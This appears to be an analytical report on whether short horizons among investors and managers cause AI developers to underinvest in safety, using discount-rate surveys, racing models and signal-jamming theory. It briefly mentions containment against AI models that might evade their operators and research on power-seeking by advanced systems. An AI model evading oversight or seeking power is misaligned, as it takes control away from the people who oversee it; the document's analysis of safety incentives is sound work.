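# Short-termism among investors and managers as a cause of underinvestment in AI safety

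## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Short-termism, which economists also call myopia, means choosing a smaller gain now over a later gain that is worth more even after allowing for the wait. Critics have long accused executives of publicly traded companies of cutting research and other investment to report better quarterly profits. A newer version of this charge is that the people who finance and run artificial intelligence (AI) developers have shorter horizons than society has, and that their companies therefore spend too little on preventing harms that would come later.

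In this claim, "safety spending" includes the money, computing power and staff time that a company devotes to preventing harm from its AI systems. It also includes the delays the company accepts, such as holding back a finished model for two more months of testing. The claim is mostly about frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

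A short horizon is only one of several reasons a company can spend too little on safety. Testing whether it is the reason at a particular company requires a few terms from finance and a version of the claim that evidence could contradict.

### What a later gain is worth today

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in five years because its owner can invest it in the meantime. The present value of a future sum is the amount today that is worth the same. It equals the future sum divided by (1 + r)^t, where t is the number of years and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate used to mark down future gains and losses.

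Companies usually use their cost of capital as the discount rate. The cost of capital is the return their investors require, which depends on what those investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If shareholders could get 10 per cent a year from comparable companies, a project that earns 6 per cent leaves them worse off, even though it makes a profit.

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million this year on better containment (the measures that keep an AI system from acting outside the limits its developer has set), which will save it $20 million in five years. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, the saving has a present value of $20 million ÷ 1.10^5, or about $12.4 million. The owners would gain from the project, so a company that turns it down is being short-termist. At a cost of capital of 20 per cent, the same saving is worth only about $8 million today, so a company that turns the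 project down is declining a bad investment, even if the public wanted the work. Governments generally evaluate such projects at a lower rate, the social discount rate, so a government and a company can disagree about the same project without either being wrong.

The calculation also works for unlikely accidents. If the containment work would prevent a loss of $2 billion that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in year five, the expected saving is again $20 million, with the same present value as before. But in 99 cases out of 100 the company spends its $10 million and sees no result, which makes the spending hard to defend in a budget meeting.

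### The claim as four links

With these terms the claim becomes a chain of four links, and all of them have to hold.

1. **Late pay-off.** Some safety spending benefits the company only after years, or only if a rare accident would otherwise have happened. Evidence that this work repays its cost within a year or two, through sales, fewer failures or easier dealings with regulators, would refute the link.
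2. **Near rewards.** The people who decide on the spending, or the investors who finance them, gain more from near results than from later results of greater present value. The link fails at a company whose decision-makers hold shares that they cannot sell for many years and keep their posts through bad quarters, and whose investors raise their valuation when it commits money to sound but distant work.
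3. **Shortfall.** Because of those rewards, the company spends less than patient owners would choose. Patient owners here are owners with the same cost of capital who count every later gain to the company in full. If comparable companies under such owners spend no more on the same work, short horizons are not lowering the figure.
4. **Serious harm.** The missing spending would have made a material difference to the chance or the size of serious harm. It would not have done so if extra money buys little protection, perhaps because nobody yet knows which research will work, or if universities, governments and charities do the work instead.

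Confidence in the whole chain has to be lower than confidence in its parts. If each of the four links has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the complete claim has about a 24 per cent chance of being true. If a link fails, safety spending may still be inadequate, but some other cause would have to explain the shortage.

The shortfall is the term readers most often get wrong, because they compare what a company spends on AI safety with what society would want it to spend. A large gap between the two does not show whether anybody's time horizon is too short.

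### Losses that owners do not bear

Patient owners may still choose far less safety than the public would like. One reason is externalities, which are costs that a company's decisions impose on others and that the company does not pay. A factory creates one if it saves $50,000 a year by emptying solvents into a river and costs the fishery downstream $200,000 a year. Its owners profit from the dumping next week and will still profit from it in thirty years. Mark Roe, a professor of corporate law at Harvard, distinguishes externalities from short-termism in *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022). He gives the example of a firm that leaks toxins into an aquifer year after year, a strategy that is both long-term and harmful.

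Limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they have put into a company, has a similar effect. A company worth $1 billion might have a 1 per cent chance this year of causing $10 billion of damage. If the accident happens, the owners lose their $1 billion, and the victims or the taxpayer bear the other $9 billion. The owners would therefore pay up to $10 million to remove the risk, while the total expected damage is $100 million. None of this gap comes from impatience, because the accident would happen within the year.

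Externalities and limited liability plausibly both affect AI developers, whose systems could injure people who never bought anything from them. Low safety spending could therefore result from short horizons, externalities, limited liability, or any mixture of the three, and only short horizons would support the claim about short-termism.

### Investors and managers

Investor short-termism is a fault in how investors value a company. By Roe's definition, stock markets are too short-term if they over-emphasise immediate corporate results and discount long-term results too heavily. The same fault could affect a private company if the venture funds that finance it place too little value on distant gains.

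Scholars dispute how common short-termism is. The financial economist Andrew Smithers (2021, *Short-termism*) quotes the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk's statement of the premise behind most complaints, that markets "systematically undervalue long-term investments". Bebchuk rejects this premise as contrary to the evidence. Roe describes the empirical work on the size of the problem as divided.

Managerial short-termism is a fault in how managers make decisions, and it can occur even when investors misjudge nothing. A chief executive who expects to leave in two years may prefer a good result now to a better one in year six, even if every shareholder would rather wait. *Short-Termism at Its Worst*, a Harvard paper on institutional corruption, lists sources of the problem inside organisations, including badly applied performance measures, the shrinking tenure of leaders, and directors who know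 too little to oversee the business effectively.

Short-termism among investors and short-termism among managers can also reinforce each other. Commentators have often proposed changing managers' pay to lengthen their horizons. *Can executive compensation reform cure short termism*, a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, predicts that such reforms would achieve little because managers would still face other pressures to hold up the current share price. Managers may cut useful spending that outsiders cannot see even when investors fully expect the cuts, which economists call signal-jamming.

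Investor and managerial short-termism should leave different evidence in a real company. Investor short-termism should appear in prices or in the terms on which funds provide money, and managerial short-termism in decisions that change as a bonus date, a share sale or a departure approaches. A founder with a twenty-year plan may depend on funds that want their money back in five, while a patient shareholder may have appointed an executive who plans quarter by quarter. A remedy that suits one of these companies would not address the problem at the other.

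### Work that pays soon and work that pays late

Short-termism would not discourage all safety spending, because much of it earns the developer money quickly. A more reliable model fabricates fewer answers, draws fewer complaints and is easier to sell to cautious customers. Even a manager who cared only about next year's revenue would pay for a good deal of this work.

Other work brings benefits late, or only in rare events. This category includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, insofar as it addresses systems more capable than today's. It also includes containment against a model that might one day try to evade its operators, and willingness to delay a release. The claim about short-termism concerns this second kind of spending.

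*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the clearest attempt to sort safety research by what companies gain from it. The researchers, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into categories and assessed how much reason reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product would give companies to do each type of work.

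The largest category, with 31 papers or 39 per cent, was research on human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. Researchers first developed the main technique for safety, then found that it also made chatbots much more helpful. Within this category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour ready-to-use methods over speculative ones such as debate, where two AI systems argue and a human judge decides. They reasoned that ready-to-use methods offer quicker and more likely benefits, and that techniques needing years of research appeal less to corporate decision-makers.

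At the other end, they found three papers on power-seeking, the possible tendency of advanced systems to gather resources and influence as a means to other goals. Most of that danger comes from future systems, so work on it brings little reputational benefit today, and some remedies would make the product less capable. They found no papers on controlling AI systems that a developer does not trust.

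This pattern fits the late pay-off link, but the study's second-largest category, mechanistic interpretability, fits it less well. This research, which accounted for 19 papers, tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand. Its commercial benefits are indirect, and most customers would not notice progress in it. Anthropic produced most of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this. If so, a developer can support slow research for reasons other than near-term rewards.

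The study is limited as evidence because it counts papers rather than money or computing power, misses safety work that companies keep unpublished, and stops in mid-2024. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to rate incentives. They point out that safety research and capabilities research have no clear boundary, so a single project may bring returns early in one respect and late in another.

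A practical way to sort a company's safety spending is to ask whether the company would fund each item if it cared only about the next year or two of revenue. A large safety budget made up of items it would fund on that basis does little to confirm or refute the claim. Companies tend to overlook this when they cite the total, and critics when they treat any cut to it as proof of short-termism.

### What the International AI Safety Reports say

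The International AI Safety Report is the broadest review of research on these matters. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an expert panel with nominees from more than 30 countries advises on it. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss developers' incentives under the heading of market failure. They write that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. They add that many potential harms fall on third parties, and that a developer that delays a release for further tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. They also say it is unclear how well existing liability law would deal with harm from AI.

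Only one of these points, the delay between action and harm, is about time. Diffuse harms and harms to third parties are externalities, and harms that nobody can trace weaken liability whether they occur early or late. The passage gives good reasons to expect too little safety spending, but rather weak support for short-termism as the cause.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was more explicit about the evidence, stating that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". It relied on economic theory for the effect of a long lag between actions and consequences, and called the empirical evidence on that effect scarce. It also gave a reason to doubt the pessimistic conclusion. A company that releases risky models may damage its reputation and lose users' trust, so its long-run interest could favour more safety than competitive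 pressure alone would suggest.

For the link between short-termism and underinvestment, both editions cite a law article about the financial crisis of 2007–2009, *Short-Termism, the Financial Crisis, and Corporate Governance* (Dallas, 2011). Bengio and colleagues cite Delaney and colleagues for the view that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk management, but that assessment is itself a reasoned judgement. The case in these reviews therefore rests on theory and analogy with other industries. It makes the claim reasonable to investigate, but the size of any effect at AI developers remains unknown.

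### The order in which to judge the claim

Rival explanations should come first, because externalities and competition between developers can also produce low spending on safety. If short horizons remain a plausible cause, the next question is how they would reduce that spending, and in particular whether managers could cut safety work whose returns come late without investors noticing. Older industries have data that AI lacks, so their evidence then gives some idea of how large the effect can be.

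The report then examines how much of a company's safety work with delayed returns outsiders can observe, who finances the company, whether it reports to a stock market each quarter, and when its executives and staff can sell their shares. Before drawing a conclusion, it considers two objections. High valuations may show that investors are already patient, and if very capable AI arrives within a few years, harms assumed to be distant may occur soon enough to matter even to short-term investors and managers. Remedies come last, because longer horizons will not make a company pay for harm that it can leave to others.

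## Separating short horizons from externalities and racing

An analyst trying to separate short horizons from externalities at a particular developer needs to know the company's discount rate and the share of the harm it would have to pay for. Racing, in which a developer cuts safety work to keep a rival from overtaking it, requires other evidence because it can lower safety spending at any discount rate.

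### Company discount rates

Most large companies set a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a project needs for managers to approve it. In finance textbooks, this rate equals the cost of capital. A gap between the two rates comes closest to measuring short-termism directly.

In *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies’ Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, Poterba and Summers (1995) surveyed chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies in the autumn of 1990. The average hurdle rate was 12.2 per cent after inflation, distinctly higher than the average return to shareholders over the previous half-century. The executives also believed that their European and Asian competitors planned further ahead, although Poterba and Summers saw no sign that American horizons had shortened during the 1980s.

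Later surveys compared hurdle rates directly with the cost of capital. In a survey by the trade magazine CFO and Duke University (CFO, 2017), 306 finance executives reported a median hurdle rate of 12 per cent and a median cost of capital of 9.8 per cent. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, instead calculated each company's cost of capital from public financial data. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?*, that cost averaged about 8 per cent, while the 127 finance chiefs who replied used an average hurdle rate of 15 per cent.

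Impatience is only one possible reason for such a gap. Jagannathan and colleagues found high hurdle rates at companies with plenty of cash but too few good managers and staff. These companies seemed to be passing over profitable projects to keep capacity for better ones. A frontier developer may be in the same position if its best researchers could work on either containment or the next model. Its high hurdle rate would then reflect a shortage of top researchers, which longer horizons would not relieve.

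The largest body of data comes from Gormsen and Huber's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025). They read transcripts of companies' quarterly calls with analysts and recorded about 7,000 statements of discount rates and costs of capital from 3,000 companies in 20 countries. Discount rates averaged 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. Companies that raised their discount rates invested less the following year.

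In the United States, the average gap grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. Much of the increase came from the cost of capital falling while most companies revised their discount rates less than once every five years. Gormsen and Huber also found wider gaps at companies with little competition or with company-specific risks. A gap of 3 to 5 points is therefore closer to an upper limit on what short horizons contribute at a typical listed company than an estimate of it. These rates are also for ordinary projects, and a developer may treat its safety budget quite differently.

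### Social discount rates

Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) and found a median long-run social discount rate of 2 per cent. The British Treasury's guidance has long set 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years of a project. Under US federal guidance from 2003, agencies should try both 3 and 7 per cent. A revision in 2023 lowered the main rate to 2 per cent, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

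The American figure of 7 per cent represents what private investment would otherwise have earned. If a company chooses between a precaution that returns 3 per cent and a factory that returns 7, the factory leaves society with more money, some of which could compensate the victims of an accident. This argument for a high social discount rate is reasonable when money can repair the damage and somebody will pay it. It is much weaker for deaths or an irreversible loss of control over AI systems.

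These official rates are all adjusted for inflation, but companies often quote rates that are not. Two-thirds of the executives in the 1990 survey did so, and Poterba and Summers converted their answers by assuming inflation of 5 per cent a year. Comparing a company's unadjusted 12 per cent with a social rate of 2 per cent overstates the difference.

### Discounted externalities

The law professors Greenfield and Partnoy (2025) argue in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities* that a company would take too few precautions even if the law made it pay for all the harm it caused, because it would discount the future payment at a higher rate than society does. They call this shortfall a separate externality that remains after ordinary externalities are eliminated.

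Greenfield and Partnoy use Boeing as their example. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people and costing the company tens of billions of dollars. They imagine managers ten years earlier who know the probability and cost of such crashes and expect Boeing to pay in full. They put Boeing's cost of capital at about 10 per cent and the social discount rate between a fraction of a percentage point and 5 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, a life lost in ten years counts as $3.9 million today at 10 per cent and $8.2 million at 2 per cent. The managers would therefore refuse a precaution that cost $5 million today for each life it saved in ten years, even though it would be worth taking at the 2 per cent social rate.

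Boeing's managers in this example use the rate their owners require, so they are not short-termist. A board could lower its hurdle rate to its cost of capital, accept full responsibility for accidents, and still spend less on safety than the public would like. Whether or not this gap is called an externality, any breakdown of a safety shortfall should list it separately.

### The risk premium

The main reply to this argument is that a company's cost of capital reflects risk as well as time. Shareholders require a return of 10 per cent rather than 2 because shares tend to lose value in recessions, when people most need the money. If the extra 8 points compensate for risk, a company that applies them is valuing the future correctly, and a government should apply them too when it evaluates an equally risky project.

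The reply is sound for a new data centre, which earns most when the economy is doing well, but not for protection against disasters. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth $1.20 to people in a bad year and 80 cents in a good one. A data centre that brings in $100 only in good years has an expected return of $50 but is worth $40. A safety measure that saves $100 only in bad years has the same expected return but is worth $60. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though the average customer gets back less than they pay in premiums.

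A risk premium therefore lowers the value of income that arrives in good times, but applying it to losses that fall in bad times wrongly shrinks them too. Companies can easily make this mistake, because adding a few points to the discount rate is a common way to be cautious about an uncertain project. Jagannathan and colleagues found signs that companies raise their rates for risks specific to their own business. If a developer expects to lose $2 billion in ten years, raising the rate from 12 to 20 per cent to allow for uncertainty halves the present value of that loss, from $0.64 billion to $0.32 billion.

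How far this applies to AI depends on when the harm would happen. An accident big enough to damage the whole economy would itself make people poorer, which supports a discount rate at or below the rate on safe government bonds. But the worst accidents might follow a boom in which AI had already made most people richer. Some premium over that rate would then be appropriate, because the people bearing the loss could better afford it.

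### A ten-year example

An invented example helps show the size of each cause. Suppose a developer could take a measure that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm ten years from now by one percentage point. The company is worth $200 billion, so that is the most it can lose. All rates are adjusted for inflation.

| Whose losses count | Discount rate | Expected loss avoided | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
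| Society's | 2% | $10 billion | $8.2 billion |
| The company's | 2% | $2 billion | $1.64 billion |
| The company's | 12% | $2 billion | $0.64 billion |

The measure is worth almost 13 times as much to society as to the company. The externality accounts for a factor of 5 and the horizon, meaning the difference between the two discount rates, for a factor of about 2.5. Because these factors multiply, I use their logarithms to calculate shares that add up to the whole gap, which gives 37 per cent for the horizon and 63 per cent for the externality.

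Subtracting the dollar figures is simpler, but the share attributed to each change then depends on the order in which the changes are made. In the table's order, the change of discount rate accounts for $1 billion of the $7.6 billion gap, or 13 per cent. If the analyst raises the rate first and then limits the company's losses, the rate change accounts for 66 per cent. Anyone quoting such a share should say how they calculated it.

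Short-termism may account for only part of the 37 per cent, since the owners themselves may want a rate well above 2 per cent. If the company's cost of capital is 9 per cent, its hurdle rate of 12 per cent is 3 points higher, which is the average difference that Gormsen and Huber found. The move from 2 to 9 per cent then explains 26 per cent of the gap in logarithms and is the kind of shortfall that Greenfield and Partnoy describe. The move from 9 to 12 per cent, which is short-termism in the strict sense, explains 11 per cent. The share due to short-termism would rise towards 37 per cent if properly advised owners would treat the measure as insurance and discount it at 2 per cent.

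The cost of the measure shows which cause is decisive:

- At $0.7 billion, patient owners with a 9 per cent cost of capital would pay for it, because it is worth $0.84 billion to them. A company that refuses it at 12 per cent is being short-termist.
- At $1.2 billion, the owners would refuse it at 9 per cent and accept it at 2 per cent.
- At $5 billion, no discount rate above zero would make it worthwhile for the company, although society would gain.

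The shares also vary with the company. A developer with only $50 billion to lose would ignore 95 per cent of the harm, and the horizon's share would fall from 37 to 24 per cent. If the 12 per cent was a nominal rate and inflation was 2 per cent, the original 37 per cent would instead be 31 per cent. The horizon's share shrinks further when the harm is closer (see the section on short AI timelines).

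### Why patient owners may race

The example leaves out rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of finishing first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe and delays its arrival.

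As more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Past a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

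A simpler example with invented numbers shows that none of this requires impatience. Two equally capable developers have a discount rate of zero. The winner earns $40 billion unless a catastrophe occurs, and a catastrophe costs each company $200 billion, whoever caused it. The risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent if both are careful, 6 per cent if one hurries and 10 per cent if both do. A developer that hurries against a careful rival has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If both hurry or both are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance. The table gives the first company's expected gain or loss.

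| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $15.6 billion | –$4.5 billion |
| Company hurries | $18.1 billion | –$2.0 billion |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry. Each then expects to lose $2 billion, whereas each would expect to gain $15.6 billion if both were careful. Dropping out would not help, because a company that left would expect to lose $10 billion if its rival alone still carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe.

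The result depends heavily on how much hurrying improves the odds. If a company that hurried beat a careful rival only 60 per cent of the time, caution would be the better choice in both columns. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) similarly finds that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead decides the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual pay-offs, arguing that racing is not in the racers' own interest because they may overestimate the prize and because racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. A company that overestimated the prize might rush for that reason alone, even if it had a long horizon and faced no real dilemma.

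### How much patience would help

An economist at Texas A&M University has tried to put numbers on the separate causes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a developer will accept it. He measures safety by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly danger of catastrophe over the whole period of development. If one rule set the pace for all developers, the required reduction would be r, their monthly discount rate. For a developer racing on its own account it is:

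Nr + κ(N – 1)π

N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Nr replaces r because each developer counts only its own share of the losses its speed imposes on the group. The second term is the reward for getting ahead of the others.

With three developers, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the required reduction is 8.3 per cent for each month of delay. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, losses to the other developers for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Gan chose the strength of the contest, rather than observing it, so that racing developers would devote half their computing power to capability research, and he describes the whole calibration as illustrative. The model excludes harm to the public,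 so its externality is much narrower than the one in the ten-year example.

His breakdown also depends on the order in which he removes the causes. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but the contest accounts for 39 per cent if he removes the externality first. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, these shares fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

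Discounting plays a small role in Gan's model partly because he assumes that developers are patient. His discount rate of 3 per cent a year is far below the hurdle rates in the surveys. At 12 per cent, with the rest of his formula unchanged, Nr rises from 0.75 to 3 points. The contest would still contribute more in his main case, at 7.5 points. In the case with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest contributes only about 1 point, less than Nr would. His model therefore supports blaming the race more than short horizons only if catastrophe is quite likely or developers' discount rates are low.

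*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tests the effect of patience more directly. In its model, two companies advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, and the risk of disaster grows as the leader moves further ahead of that knowledge. Greater patience makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, because patient companies give more weight to the higher risks late in a race. If the risk is constant once the leader has passed the safe level, patience doesn't affect which outcomes are possible.

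Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and restraint are both stable at intermediate levels of risk. The two companies would generally prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, because the result depends on how the other responds. Even a patient board may face this situation, and its low safety spending would then be weak evidence of a short horizon.

### Two decisions at Anthropic

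Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company says it will have in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version in force from 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

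The new condition depends on a rival's position rather than on a quarterly result or a funding date. This is consistent with racing, and owners with very long horizons might have approved it. But a company under pressure to show revenue could also have given this explanation, because competition is a more respectable reason than impatience. Anthropic's behaviour with a clear lead would be better evidence, because racing would not then explain a decision to continue without adequate safeguards.

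In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to the news agency ANI (September 2026), the essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the developers, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

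A company can admit evaluators without losing much ground to a competitor, but it could lose the lead by slowing down alone. Making a slowdown depend on what others do is therefore consistent with a race. Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Bueno de Mesquita's view that companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh attribute to critics of government intervention the less generous view that such rules could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

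The models differ on what a company gives up when it abandons a promise to act even if its rivals don't. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's main case, when one of three developers slows to the pace of a common rule, the others reduce the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals may speed up in response to a modest slowdown. Anthropic's earlier pledge could therefore have had some value even without binding any competitor, but how much depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

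### What each cause predicts

The cause of a single decision is rarely clear, so it is more useful to watch how safety spending responds when circumstances change. Owners may become more patient after a long-term shareholder takes control. A court ruling may increase a developer's liability, and rivals may slow down after they have an accident or face a new regulation.

Evidence from liability changes needs particular care because a new law normally applies to every developer, so it may slow rivals as well. A rise in safety spending could then be explained by either an externality or a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe releases even in a race that companies enter at an expected loss. A ruling that affects one company but not its competitors gives a cleaner comparison. The predictions below assume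 that only one condition changes at a time.

| Main cause of low safety spending | Owners become more patient | Liability rises | Rivals slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizons | Spending on work with late benefits rises | Spending rises for harms expected soon, and less for distant ones | Little change |
| Externalities | Little change, because others still bear most of the harm | Spending rises, up to the amount the company could lose | Little change |
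| Racing | Little change if the danger is constant, some rise if it grows as the race goes on | Spending rises if the added liability outweighs the gain from finishing first | Spending rises, unless the company uses the chance to get ahead |

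## Why managers cut spending that investors cannot see

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) shows that managers can gain by cutting worthwhile spending even when investors know they are cutting too much. In the 1980s many economists thought that a chief executive who cared about the share price had no reason to make such cuts, because investors would see through profits that came from neglecting the future and the share price would fall.

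His explanation applies only to spending that outsiders cannot see, which may include much of the safety work at an AI developer. To outsiders, the salaries of researchers who work on containment look like any other salaries, and an extra month of testing looks like a month of slow sales.

### The signal-jamming model

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Neither the manager nor the investors can observe the two parts separately. Investors use total earnings to forecast future earnings, so a good year raises the share price.

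The manager can also raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's by turning down projects that would have returned more than the company's discount rate. The first projects turned down are barely worth doing, but each further dollar of current earnings costs more in future earnings. Investors know that managers do this, but they cannot see how much any one manager does it. Stein accepts that investors can easily see a new factory. His examples of hidden investment are hiring extra staff to look after clients, which is counted among other operating expenses, and charging low prices to win loyal customers.

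The manager owns shares and will sell some of them at today's price. Investors estimate how much a manager in this position would inflate earnings and subtract that amount from the reported figure, so on average they value the company correctly. But the manager cannot change what they subtract. If the manager stopped inflating earnings, the reported figure would fall, investors would still make the usual deduction, and they would conclude that the business had got worse.

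Stein compares the result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. Everyone would be better off if managers left earnings alone and investors trusted the reported figures. But if investors trusted those figures, managers would have a reason to inflate them.

### A worked example

A simplified version shows how large the cut can be. Suppose a company's earnings this year are

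y = θ − s + noise

where θ is the quality of the company and s is its unseen safety spending. The spending later brings the company benefits with a present value of 20√s, so the first dollars do the most good. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

Patient owners would choose the spending s that maximizes 20√s − s. An extra dollar of spending brings in 10/√s dollars, so they would stop when 10/√s equals 1, at $100 million. The benefits are then worth $200 million and the net value is $100 million.

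The manager puts weight w on today's share price and 1 − w on the company's true value. Each dollar by which earnings differ from what investors expected moves the company's market value by β dollars. An extra dollar of safety spending therefore lowers the market value by β, and it changes the true value by 10/√s − 1. The manager stops where the two effects balance:

10/√s = 1 + wβ/(1 − w)

With β = 1, the results are as follows.

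| Weight on today's price (w) | Safety spending | Return required on the last dollar | Net value of the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1.00 | $100 million |
| 0.2 | $64 million | $1.25 | $96 million |
| 0.5 | $25 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

The required return works like a hurdle rate, a comparison Stein also makes. Signal-jamming is therefore one possible reason companies in the surveys set hurdle rates above their cost of capital.

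Investors expect the manager with w = 0.5, who gives market value and true value equal weight, to spend $25 million. If this manager spends $100 million instead, earnings come in $75 million below expectations and the market value falls by $75 million. The true value rises by only $25 million, so the manager is worse off.

If investors trusted the manager to spend the full $100 million, cutting spending to $25 million would raise the company's earnings and market value by $75 million but reduce its true value by $25 million. The manager would gain by breaking that trust, so investors have no reason to trust the manager. With spending at $25 million, neither side wants to change anything, even though the company is worth $25 million less than it could be, which also makes the manager's own shares worth less.

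At w = 0.2 the manager cuts spending by 36 per cent, but the owners lose only 4 per cent of the spending's net value, which they might not notice. If the benefits to everyone, including the company, are three times the company's own (60√s), the same cut costs society $84 million and the owners $4 million. The manager's cut is still only $36 million of the $836 million shortfall in spending. The externality accounts for the other $800 million, because even patient owners would spend only $100 million, while the best level for society is $900 million.

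β matters as much as the weight. In Stein's model, β is the share of an earnings surprise that investors expect to last, divided by the discount rate. If investors expect 30 cents of each unexpected dollar of earnings to recur every year and discount at 10 per cent, β is 3. The manager with w = 0.2 then spends about $33 million rather than $64 million.

The manager makes no cut if investors can see s and understand what it is worth. Investors then add the spending back to earnings and count its later benefits, so the share price moves exactly as the true value does. The manager spends $100 million at any weight on the share price up to and including 1. But if investors saw the spending and thought it worthless, each dollar would still take a dollar off the market value, and the manager would cut as deeply as in the table.

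### Spending that investors can see but cannot judge

A manager who cares about today's share price may invest too much or too little, depending on what investors cannot observe. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, found that companies invest too little in long-term projects when investors cannot observe how much they invest. If investors can observe the amount but not how productive it is, companies invest too much, because heavy investment suggests that the manager knows of good opportunities.

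Suppose that investing s million dollars returns 20√s million at a strong company and 10√s million at a weak one, and only the managers know which is which. If investors knew too, the strong company would invest $100 million and the weak one $25 million. But if investors assumed that any company investing $100 million was strong, the weak one would copy it. With w = 0.5, the strong company has to invest about $171 million to make copying no longer worthwhile. This reduces the net value of its investment from $100 million to about $90 million.

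Computing capacity fits this second case fairly well. Developers announce data-centre contracts, but outsiders don't know how much revenue the capacity will earn. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion. Dario Amodei called such announcements "kind of frothy" and hinted that some rivals were borrowing too much, though he was talking about his competitors. A race between developers or a sound forecast of demand would also explain the deals.

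Bebchuk and Stole's result predicts that a developer with short horizons will buy too much visible computing capacity and do too little unseen safety work. A long contract for a data centre is therefore weak evidence that a company is patient about safety. The same computers may serve both purposes, and moving a tenth of them from training new models to safety research would slow the next product without changing the announced total.

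Some evidence suggests that overinvestment is common where spending is visible. In *How Much Value Does Accounting Imprecision Enhance?*, Liang (2019) estimated that companies on average invest more than they would if investors had full information, and that imprecise accounting had reduced this excess by 28.6 per cent for capital spending and 4.9 per cent for research and development. These estimates depend on Liang's model. They also concern categories of spending that companies report in their accounts, so they are no guide to work that the accounts do not identify.

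### Measured and unmeasured work inside a company

Employees may put too little effort into unmeasured work even at a company with no share price to support. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. A factory worker on piece rates may neglect machine maintenance, and a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time teaching creative thinking. Sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well.

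An AI developer could easily create this problem by accident if it paid engineering managers a bonus for releasing models on time and also let them decide how long to search for dangerous behaviour. Everyone can check the release date, but almost nobody can check how thorough the search was, because a report with few findings could mean either that the model is safe or that the test was hurried. The bonus therefore gives managers a reason to hurry the test, no matter how patient the owners are.

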